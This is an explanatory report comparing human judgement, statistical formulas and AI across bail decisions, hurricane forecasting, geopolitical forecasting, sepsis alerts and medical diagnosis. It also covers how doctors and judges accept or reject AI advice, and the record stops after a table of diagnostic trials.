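The American psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished two kinds of prediction in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person considers the available information and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines the information in the same way every time. The two methods differ in how they combine information, not in who collects it, so a formula can include a psychiatrist's rating of a patient's mood.

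Parole decisions can be based on human judgement or on a statistical method. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how a case in Pennsylvania passed from prison staff to a case analyst and then to an interviewer, each of whom made a judgement. A statistical method might instead add up points for the previous convictions and breaches of prison rules in the same file.

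Meehl found about 20 studies that compared statistical prediction with expert judgment. The statistical method did at least as well in all of them, although many of the formulas were crude. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later combined 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, and experts did substantially better in 6–16%. The rest were close to ties, which still favour the formula in practice because it costs much less than an expert's time. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from an interview.

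A formula weighs each fact the same way in every case, which is one advantage it has over a person. Suppose a formula's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with what later happens. An interviewer uses the same weights on average but is sometimes tired or swayed by the previous case, so her ratings of the same files on two different days have a correlation of only 0.64. Her ratings then have a correlation of 0.5 × √0.64, or 0.4, with the outcome, which is a fifth lower than the formula's solely because she is inconsistent.

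*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) studied 29 clinicians who used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses, and the formulas were generally more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (Dawes, 1979) showed that even formulas that weight every input equally often outperform experts, if someone has chosen sensible inputs.

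Formulas also benefit from better feedback. A statistician sets a formula's weights using hundreds or thousands of recorded outcomes. A parole interviewer may hear about a few people who committed new crimes but little about those who found work. She can never learn how the people she kept in prison would have behaved.

The best-known objection is that people know exceptional facts that a formula lacks. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but the clinician knows he has just broken his leg, so she should ignore the formula. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, Meehl replied that mental health professionals rarely have information as clear as a broken leg.

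If a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80% of people, an expert who overrides it for ten of them improves the results only if it was wrong about at least six of the ten. The expert therefore has to find cases in which the formula is more likely to be wrong than right, not just less reliable than usual. Most people seem to overestimate how often they can do this. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges in the bail courts it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

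Clinicians do sometimes know a relevant fact that a formula leaves out, such as a patient's broken leg, and this objection is strongest where the formula has few inputs. A modern language model that reads the whole case file might find a note about the leg, but it can't use something the clinician saw and nobody wrote down.

### Bail and the problem of missing outcomes

Judges in the United States often decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand New York City cases to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court, based on their age, current charge and criminal record. In a simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk cut missed court appearances by about 25% with no change in the number jailed, or cut the number jailed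 by about 42% with no increase in missed appearances.

The judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to predict the judges' own decisions and found signs that the judges were treating noise as information, the same inconsistency that hurt the clinicians' predictions. They found similar results in national data.

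Such gains are hard to confirm because courts observe outcomes only for the people they release. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. Fifty come to court with relatives who promise to bring them back, and 10% of these defendants would miss their trial if released. The other fifty come alone, and 50% of them would miss it if released. The judge notices the relatives, releases the fifty defendants who came with them, and jails the rest.

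The court's records will show 5 missed trials among 50 releases, or 10%. An algorithm that has only the files will give all 100 defendants a risk of 10%, although the true average is 30%. If the court followed the algorithm and released everyone, it would expect 10 missed trials but get 30. The judge knew something useful that was not in the files, but her knowledge looks worthless because the records have no outcomes for the defendants she did not release.

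Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by comparing strict and lenient judges. Cases were assigned more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 out of 100 defendants, of whom 20 miss court, while a strict judge releases 80, of whom 16 miss court. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90 and let the algorithm choose ten more people to jail. If seven of those ten missed court, the remaining 80 include only 13 who did, compared with the strict judge's 16. The algorithm chooses only among people who were released, so all their outcomes are on record.

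This method can test only whether an algorithm is better at choosing additional people to jail. The main simulation also releases some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers estimated how those people would have behaved from the outcomes of similar defendants who were released. They then checked how the results would change if the jailed defendants were riskier than they appeared from their files. The gains remained, but only in simulation. A real judge can ignore the algorithm, and may care about things it doesn't predict. The researchers partly addressed the second problem by showing that an algorithm could reduce failures without increasing racial disparities in jailing.

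### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting avoids the problem of missing outcomes. Satellites track every hurricane, and the forecaster's decision has no effect on its path. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center publish a new prediction every six hours, so they also get the prompt feedback that parole interviewers lack. Hurricane forecasting should therefore be where people have the best chance of competing with AI at prediction.

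Traditional computer models forecast a storm by solving equations for the motion of the atmosphere, while Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from historical records. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find very subtle relationships in past weather that a person could not extract.

The center's own *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts with DeepMind's for the same storms at the same times. The errors below are average distances, in nautical miles, between the storms' predicted and actual centres.

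| Time ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's three days ahead in the Atlantic and 27% smaller four days ahead in the eastern Pacific. The official forecasts had a small lead at five days in the Atlantic, but it means little because the five-day figures are based on only 59 forecasts there and 49 in the Pacific, many of them for the same few storms. That lead seems to have disappeared in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports preliminary figures up to 6 September that put DeepMind ahead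 of the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days.

Three days before Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October, the model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, according to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). The main American and European physics-based systems put landfall at least a day too late.

People have done better against AI in forecasting a storm's strength. In 2025 the official wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as DeepMind's in the Atlantic and more accurate at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's strength forecasts matched the official ones in 2026. The European weather centre's AI model predicted strength less accurately than an estimate from past averages would have, until its developers introduced a correction in August.

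The official forecasters in these comparisons study many computer models. In 2025 the center began using the new AI models as guidance, although the National Weather Service describes that season as one of experimentation. The forecasters therefore had access to AI advice and still predicted tracks less accurately than the best AI alone.

Part of the gap is deliberate, because human forecasters wait to see whether a shift in a storm's predicted path lasts before they adopt it. A computer model can shift the path back and forth every few hours, and officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps changing. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's predictions shifted back and forth while the official ones moved steadily east. DeepMind had the lower average error, but Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.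 An emergency manager might reasonably prefer a steadier forecast even if it was slightly less accurate.

### Forecasts of world events

Elections, wars and company results are harder to forecast than storms because they have fewer precedents and no equations describe them. In research that began in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that subject experts were barely better than chance at predicting political and economic events. He later identified a small group who were much better, and called them superforecasters.

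ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with human forecasters. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports a score of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI and 62.8 for ordinary people. General-purpose language models with no special preparation scored just over 61. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who answers "50%" to everything scores 50. Someone who gave a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened, and 31.1% to every event that didn't, would score 68.9. Even the best human and AI scores are closer to 50 than to 100.

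The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models. Progress was slightly faster than the institute's earlier central estimate, which had AI drawing level in late 2026.

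The benchmark has a serious weakness, which the institute acknowledges. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if developers enter enough systems, one will eventually beat the superforecasters' score by luck. The point is sound, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the result.

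Some of the questions also come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the entrants receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no entrant, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price by August. Copying it would have been a very strong strategy, so a high score on these questions doesn't prove that a system can forecast well without a market price.

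The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a fairer test, in which professionals and AI programs answer the same questions in the same period and the programs can't see the professionals' answers. In spring 2026, a team of ten professionals competed against the ten best programs on 99 questions. The AI team scored −1.25, where zero means equal performance, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier it had scored −20.03. By the summer the gap had narrowed to 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the professionals still beat every individual program.

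AI is now roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters, but not clearly better. Matching their accuracy is enough to change what organisations can do, because a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*), while an AI can answer at once. Human and AI forecasters both have a poor record of forecasting AI itself. Earlier in 2026, leading forecasters of both kinds gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year, and AI went on to solve one.

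### Sepsis alarms and the limits of prediction

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can kill within hours, so hospitals want to identify it early. Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, sold a program that calculated each patient's risk from the records. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

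At the threshold used in the study, the program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alarms for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It did identify some patients whom doctors had been slow to treat, but these were just 7% of the sepsis cases. A hospital would have had to investigate many alarms for each patient it helped.

Even an AUC of 0.63 may overstate how well such a program predicts sepsis if it is partly following the doctors. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics, and these actions enter the records that the program uses. Its risk score can then rise because the doctor has already recognised the problem. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in Epic's program. The AUC was 0.87 when predictions from the whole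 hospital stay were included. It fell to 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, little better than chance, for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

Epic revised its sepsis program in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Other systems have produced more encouraging results. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS at five hospitals and found that the death rate among sepsis patients was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. However, patients who got a quick response may have differed in other ways. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) reported that the sepsis death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced another program, COMPOSER. That study compared periods before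 and after the change, so other improvements in care could explain part of the fall. AI may still be able to predict sepsis despite the failure of Epic's program, but hospitals need to test how well each system does so while a warning would still be useful.

Some outcomes are hard to predict with any method. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 research teams data on about 4,200 American families. There were almost 13,000 variables, covering each child from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers measured success by

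R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

so 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Complex machine learning did hardly better than a simple formula with four variables that an expert had chosen.

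Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They concluded in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms. Some important events happen after data collection ends, and surveys don't record others. More data can still help. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) used Danish records covering millions of people to predict early death better than existing methods. But death is strongly related to age and illness, which registers record well, so this result doesn't show that evictions can be predicted.

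If the best available R² for such outcomes is 0.05, an AI may predict them more accurately than a welfare office's staff and still be wrong about most of the families it flags. The staff's poor predictions may therefore not be a good enough reason for the office to rely on AI.

### Predicting the wrong thing

A program can also predict its target accurately when the target is a poor proxy for what the organisation cares about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The health systems wanted to find the sickest patients, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost. Sick people generally need expensive treatment, but Black patients generated lower costs than equally ill White patients, partly because they had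 less access to care.

At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. If the software had ranked people by illness, the Black share of those enrolled would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. Its cost predictions were accurate for both groups, so checking them against actual costs would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers and the manufacturer included health in the prediction target, the disparity fell by 84%.

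The bail algorithm raises a similar concern. Court records show whether a defendant missed a hearing, but not why. A defendant who fled and one who had no bus fare have the same label in the data, even though a text message might be enough to bring the second one to court.

### Risk and the effect of a decision

Even with the right target, a prediction doesn't show what effect a decision would have. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. In the data, patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients, because doctors knew these patients were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked.

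The prediction was correct for patients who received that care. A hospital that used it to send people with asthma home would have taken away the treatment that made their risk low. A neural network was the most accurate model in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for a simpler model. The team decided not to use the network on patients because it might have learned other such patterns that nobody could see.

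A patient at high risk may benefit little from treatment. For example, a drug might reduce one patient's risk of dying from 60% to 58% and another's from 20% to 8%. A program that ranks patients by risk would put the first patient ahead of the second, even though the drug would reduce the second patient's risk by six times as much. To learn how much a drug helps different patients, researchers have to compare similar patients with and without it, ideally by assigning it at random.

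The same difficulty arises with world events, where experiments are usually not possible. A government may want to know what would happen to crime if it cut police funding. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested questions of the form "if X happens, will Y?" about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Even a good answer could mislead. If a party tended to win elections during recessions, for example, its victory would predict a weak economy without causing one. An AI could try to separate causation from correlation by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. At least one company does something like this, but there are no studies yet of how well it works. The institute is using a computer strategy game as a test, because researchers can replay a game from the same position and change one thing.

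### When predictions change the data

When people act on a prediction about a patient or defendant, they can change the predicted outcome, which they can't do with a hurricane's path. Suppose a sepsis program flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without early treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The records then show that only 10 of the flagged patients became seriously ill, so a useful program appears to have raised 90 false alarms. If its developers retrain it on these records, it will learn that such patients are fairly safe and may stop flagging them. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call predictions that influence their own targets "performative".

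A prediction can appear more accurate than it is if it influences the data used to check it. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran a policing algorithm on records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. It would have repeatedly sent officers to mostly Black and low-income areas, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. Officers tend to record more crime where they patrol, so the new records would seem to confirm the algorithm's predictions.

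An organisation can limit both effects by recording what people did in response to each prediction and by making some decisions at random. A hospital could, for example, withhold alerts for a small random group of patients and compare their outcomes with those of other patients. Withholding alerts is easy to justify while doctors don't know whether they help. It becomes much harder once doctors have good reason to think the alerts save lives, even though the hospital still needs such data to keep the program accurate.

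## Do people decide better with AI advice than people or AI alone?

People usually make better decisions with AI advice than without it, but an AI that is more accurate than they are usually does even better alone. In recent trials, doctors who used language models scored higher than unaided doctors but lower than the models alone, largely because they rejected advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

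An AI's accuracy doesn't determine how well a person will decide with its help. She still has to choose when to follow its advice, and she can go wrong by following bad advice or ignoring good advice.

### Averages across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together, so the researchers could test for both augmentation and synergy. They expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

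On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But there was no synergy on average, because the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

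One group of researchers ran the same experiment on different tasks, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. The table shows the share of correct answers on two of the tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. For example, a participant who knows birds can see when the AI has confused two species, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding whether the AI is right.

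The results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or court. The analysis excluded tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, where working together might help most. About 85% of the results came from choices between fixed options. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but there were too few results to rule out chance. The baseline is also hard to beat, because it is whichever of the two did better alone, which an organisation may not know in advance.

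Most of those experiments predate the spread of modern language models, so *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. It found the same pattern, with augmentation of 0.53 and synergy of −0.35, although only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may contain undetected errors.

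### What it takes to beat the AI

Simple arithmetic explains why augmentation is common and synergy is rare. Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 600, only the AI is right on 200, only the doctor on 100, and neither on the last 100. Alone, the doctor gets 700 right and the AI gets 800.

The doctor now sees the AI's answer to each question before she gives her final one. When they agree, she has no reason to change her mind, so the advice matters only in the 300 cases where they disagree. Her accuracy with advice is

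b + r1·d1 + (1 − r2)·d2

where b is the share of cases that both get right, d1 the share that only the AI gets right, and d2 the share that only the doctor gets right. When they disagree, r1 is how often she follows the AI if it is right, and r2 is how often she follows it if it is wrong. If she follows half of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, she gets 600 + 100 + 70 = 770 answers right. She has improved by 70 but is still 30 behind the AI.

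She does better with advice than alone if r1·d1 is greater than r2·d2, meaning that the advice corrects more of her answers than it spoils. This is easy when the AI is more accurate than she is. Even if she followed advice at random, so that r1 and r2 were equal, she would gain, because the AI is right more often than she is when they disagree.

To beat the AI, she needs

(1 − r2)·d2 > (1 − r1)·d1

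so she must catch more of the AI's errors than she rejects of its correct answers. In the example she catches 70 errors and rejects 100 correct answers. Getting better at spotting bad advice wouldn't be enough, since catching all 100 of the AI's errors would only bring her level with it. But if she still followed 30% of the wrong advice, she would beat the AI by following more than 65% of the right advice. Following advice at random can never achieve this, because it always produces a score between hers and the AI's.

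The participants who looked for fake reviews scored 69%, no better than if they had accepted about 78% of the AI's advice at random. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them was right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. The participants came much closer to that upper limit with the birds.

Real decisions fit the formula fairly well. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. The physicians got 521 of 736 answers right alone and 608 with the AI. When they disagreed with the AI, they followed 64% of its right advice and 35% of its wrong advice. The formula gives 614 correct answers, six more than the actual count, because physicians sometimes dropped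 a right answer that the AI had also given. The study's counts imply that the AI alone was right 644 times. The physicians caught 31 of its errors but rejected 61 of its correct answers.

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient for synergy, provided that people never abandon an answer the AI agrees with. They also examine seven medical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the paper's counts and cover only the cases in which the clinician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, or the reverse.

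| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |
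| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |

Synergy appeared only in the last three studies, where the clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI. Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts point to a different cause. In those four studies, the clinicians rejected at least 85% of the wrong advice, so they were still correcting the AI. They fell short of it because they also rejected most of the right advice. (The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies, including all four failures, and the X-ray study used only 12 images.)

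### Counting the same evidence twice

The formula shows the effect of accepting or rejecting advice but doesn't explain why people misjudge advice. One reason is that a person and an AI often rely on the same evidence. Suppose 20% of patients with a certain cough have pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 50%. A doctor who sees the shadow estimates 50%, and an AI that has only the same X-ray also reports 50%.

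The AI's report adds no new evidence, so the doctor should keep her estimate at 50%. But she may be tempted to treat the report as a second, independent sign of pneumonia. The shadow already raised the odds fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1. Counting it again would raise them to 4:1, or 80%, which might be enough for her to start a treatment the patient doesn't need.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake mathematically. In the model, the benefit of advice is the value of the information the AI has and the person lacks, minus the harm from the person's errors in combining that information with her own. Advice can therefore leave someone who double-counts worse off, but a perfectly rational person could never lose by receiving it, because she could ignore it.

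In the model, whether advice helps depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. When the overlap is low, advice helps even people who double-count the shared information. When the overlap is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, and only a more capable AI can help them decide better than either would alone. When the overlap is high, the best arrangement is always the person alone or the AI alone. At every level of overlap, a sufficiently good AI does better without the person. This assumes that people keep making the same mistake as the AI improves, so training them to use advice better could delay the point at which the AI does better alone.

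Radiologists made the same mistake in an experiment. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve it.

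The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, improving when the AI was confident and getting worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues tested several explanations. The one that best fitted the data was that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and also wrongly treated it as independent of what they had seen in the image themselves. In their model, giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make advice harmful, so the harm has to come from double-counting the evidence that the radiologist and the AI share. The researchers calculated that it would be best to leave most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and to give few to a radiologist with AI advice.

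### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can cause far larger errors than double-counting. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

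The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced did much worse after bad advice. These results don't show how large the drop would be in ordinary practice, because 30% of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

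People can also rely too much on an AI when it flags nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening specialists in Britain examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. The specialists detected a median of 71% of the cancers the AI failed to mark when they worked alone, and 39% when they had the AI. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

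Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their 2025 trial in Pakistan included 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

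Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The difference was probably larger for the physicians who read the bad advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, which wasn't enough to prevent the drop in scores but may have reduced it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial with similar physicians, in which showing an accuracy rating beside each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points.

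In a reply to the first trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that any wrong information would mislead doctors. Sánchez cites some evidence for this from an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If they are misled by wrong advice whatever its source, "automation bias" may be a misleading name for part of what these experiments measure. Wrong advice from AI is still a practical concern, because a hospital that installs an AI adds a source of advice that can repeat the same error to every doctor.

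Some apparent overreliance is also coincidence, because people and AI programs find the same cases difficult. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, by Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), an AI assistant listened to simulated consultations and suggested diagnoses. When its main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, and physicians who couldn't see it did so in 38.8%. The 17-point difference is a better estimate of the assistant's influence than the 55.8% figure, though with only 13 physicians it could be due to chance.

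Feedback might correct misplaced trust over time. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed physicians 60 fictitious patients whom an AI had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a new drug. The physicians chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

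The physicians gave the drug more often to patients labeled "highly sensitive" and generally kept trusting the labels. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and they failed to notice that either. Their own choices made the error harder to discover, because a doctor who gives the drug mostly to one group will see most of the recoveries on treatment in that group and may conclude that the label was right. It was reasonable to believe the labels at first, since the physicians had no other information about the patients, but 60 outcomes should have raised doubts.

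Errors may be even harder to catch when they are rare. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that people tend to monitor highly reliable systems poorly, so clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few mistakes an accurate AI makes.

### Rejecting right advice

Doctors who distrust a very accurate AI can lose most of its benefit. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that uses measurements from heart ultrasound scans. Among 200 patients, the program flagged all 100 severe cases, 18 of the 50 moderate cases and none of the 50 milder ones. Five cardiologists read every scan both with and without its help.

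The cardiologists identified 79.4% of the severe cases alone and 83.8% with the program, an increase small enough to be due to chance. They finished about 24% faster with the program. None of them consistently accepted its advice. Most of their errors involved a form of the disease in which blood flows through the narrowed valve at a deceptively low speed, and they still missed many of these cases after the program flagged them. The company that developed the program was involved in the study, and half of the patients had severe disease, far more than a cardiologist would normally see, but neither fact explains why the cardiologists rejected so many correct flags.

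Most of the bail judges whom Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied rejected more of an algorithm's correct recommendations than its incorrect ones. Banning overrides would probably reduce a court's errors overall, but the court would lose the corrections made by the minority of judges who did better than the algorithm.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Professional forecasters discounted the algorithm's advice, which made their forecasts less accurate.

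The two findings are compatible because a person may trust an algorithm before seeing it fail, then judge it more harshly than a human adviser for the same mistake. The cardiologists may have changed so few of their diagnoses partly because experts have their own opinions to fall back on. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, in contrast, first received ten correct suggestions in a row.

It's hard to make people reject less right advice without making them accept more wrong advice, because anything that makes advice more persuasive can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In the skin disease study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians said whether each source that the AI cited supported its answer. When they thought that at least one did, they accepted 77% of the advice that would have corrected them, compared with 34% when they thought that none did. But when the AI was wrong and they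 were right, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support the AI, compared with 23 of 25 when none did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference.

### Do better models change the result?

In the best-known trial with a language model, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians a set of difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4, only slightly above the 74% without it and well below the 92% that GPT-4 scored alone.

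Later trials have found larger benefits. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues tested GPT-5 on complex kidney cases with 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists. They also describe a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that compared two ways of working with an AI. *RareLens* (2026) reports how often physicians handled a rare disease case correctly from beginning to end. The table compares these results with those of the GPT-4 and skin disease studies.

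| Task | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General diagnosis (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| General diagnosis (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Skin disease questions (Llama-4 Scout) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
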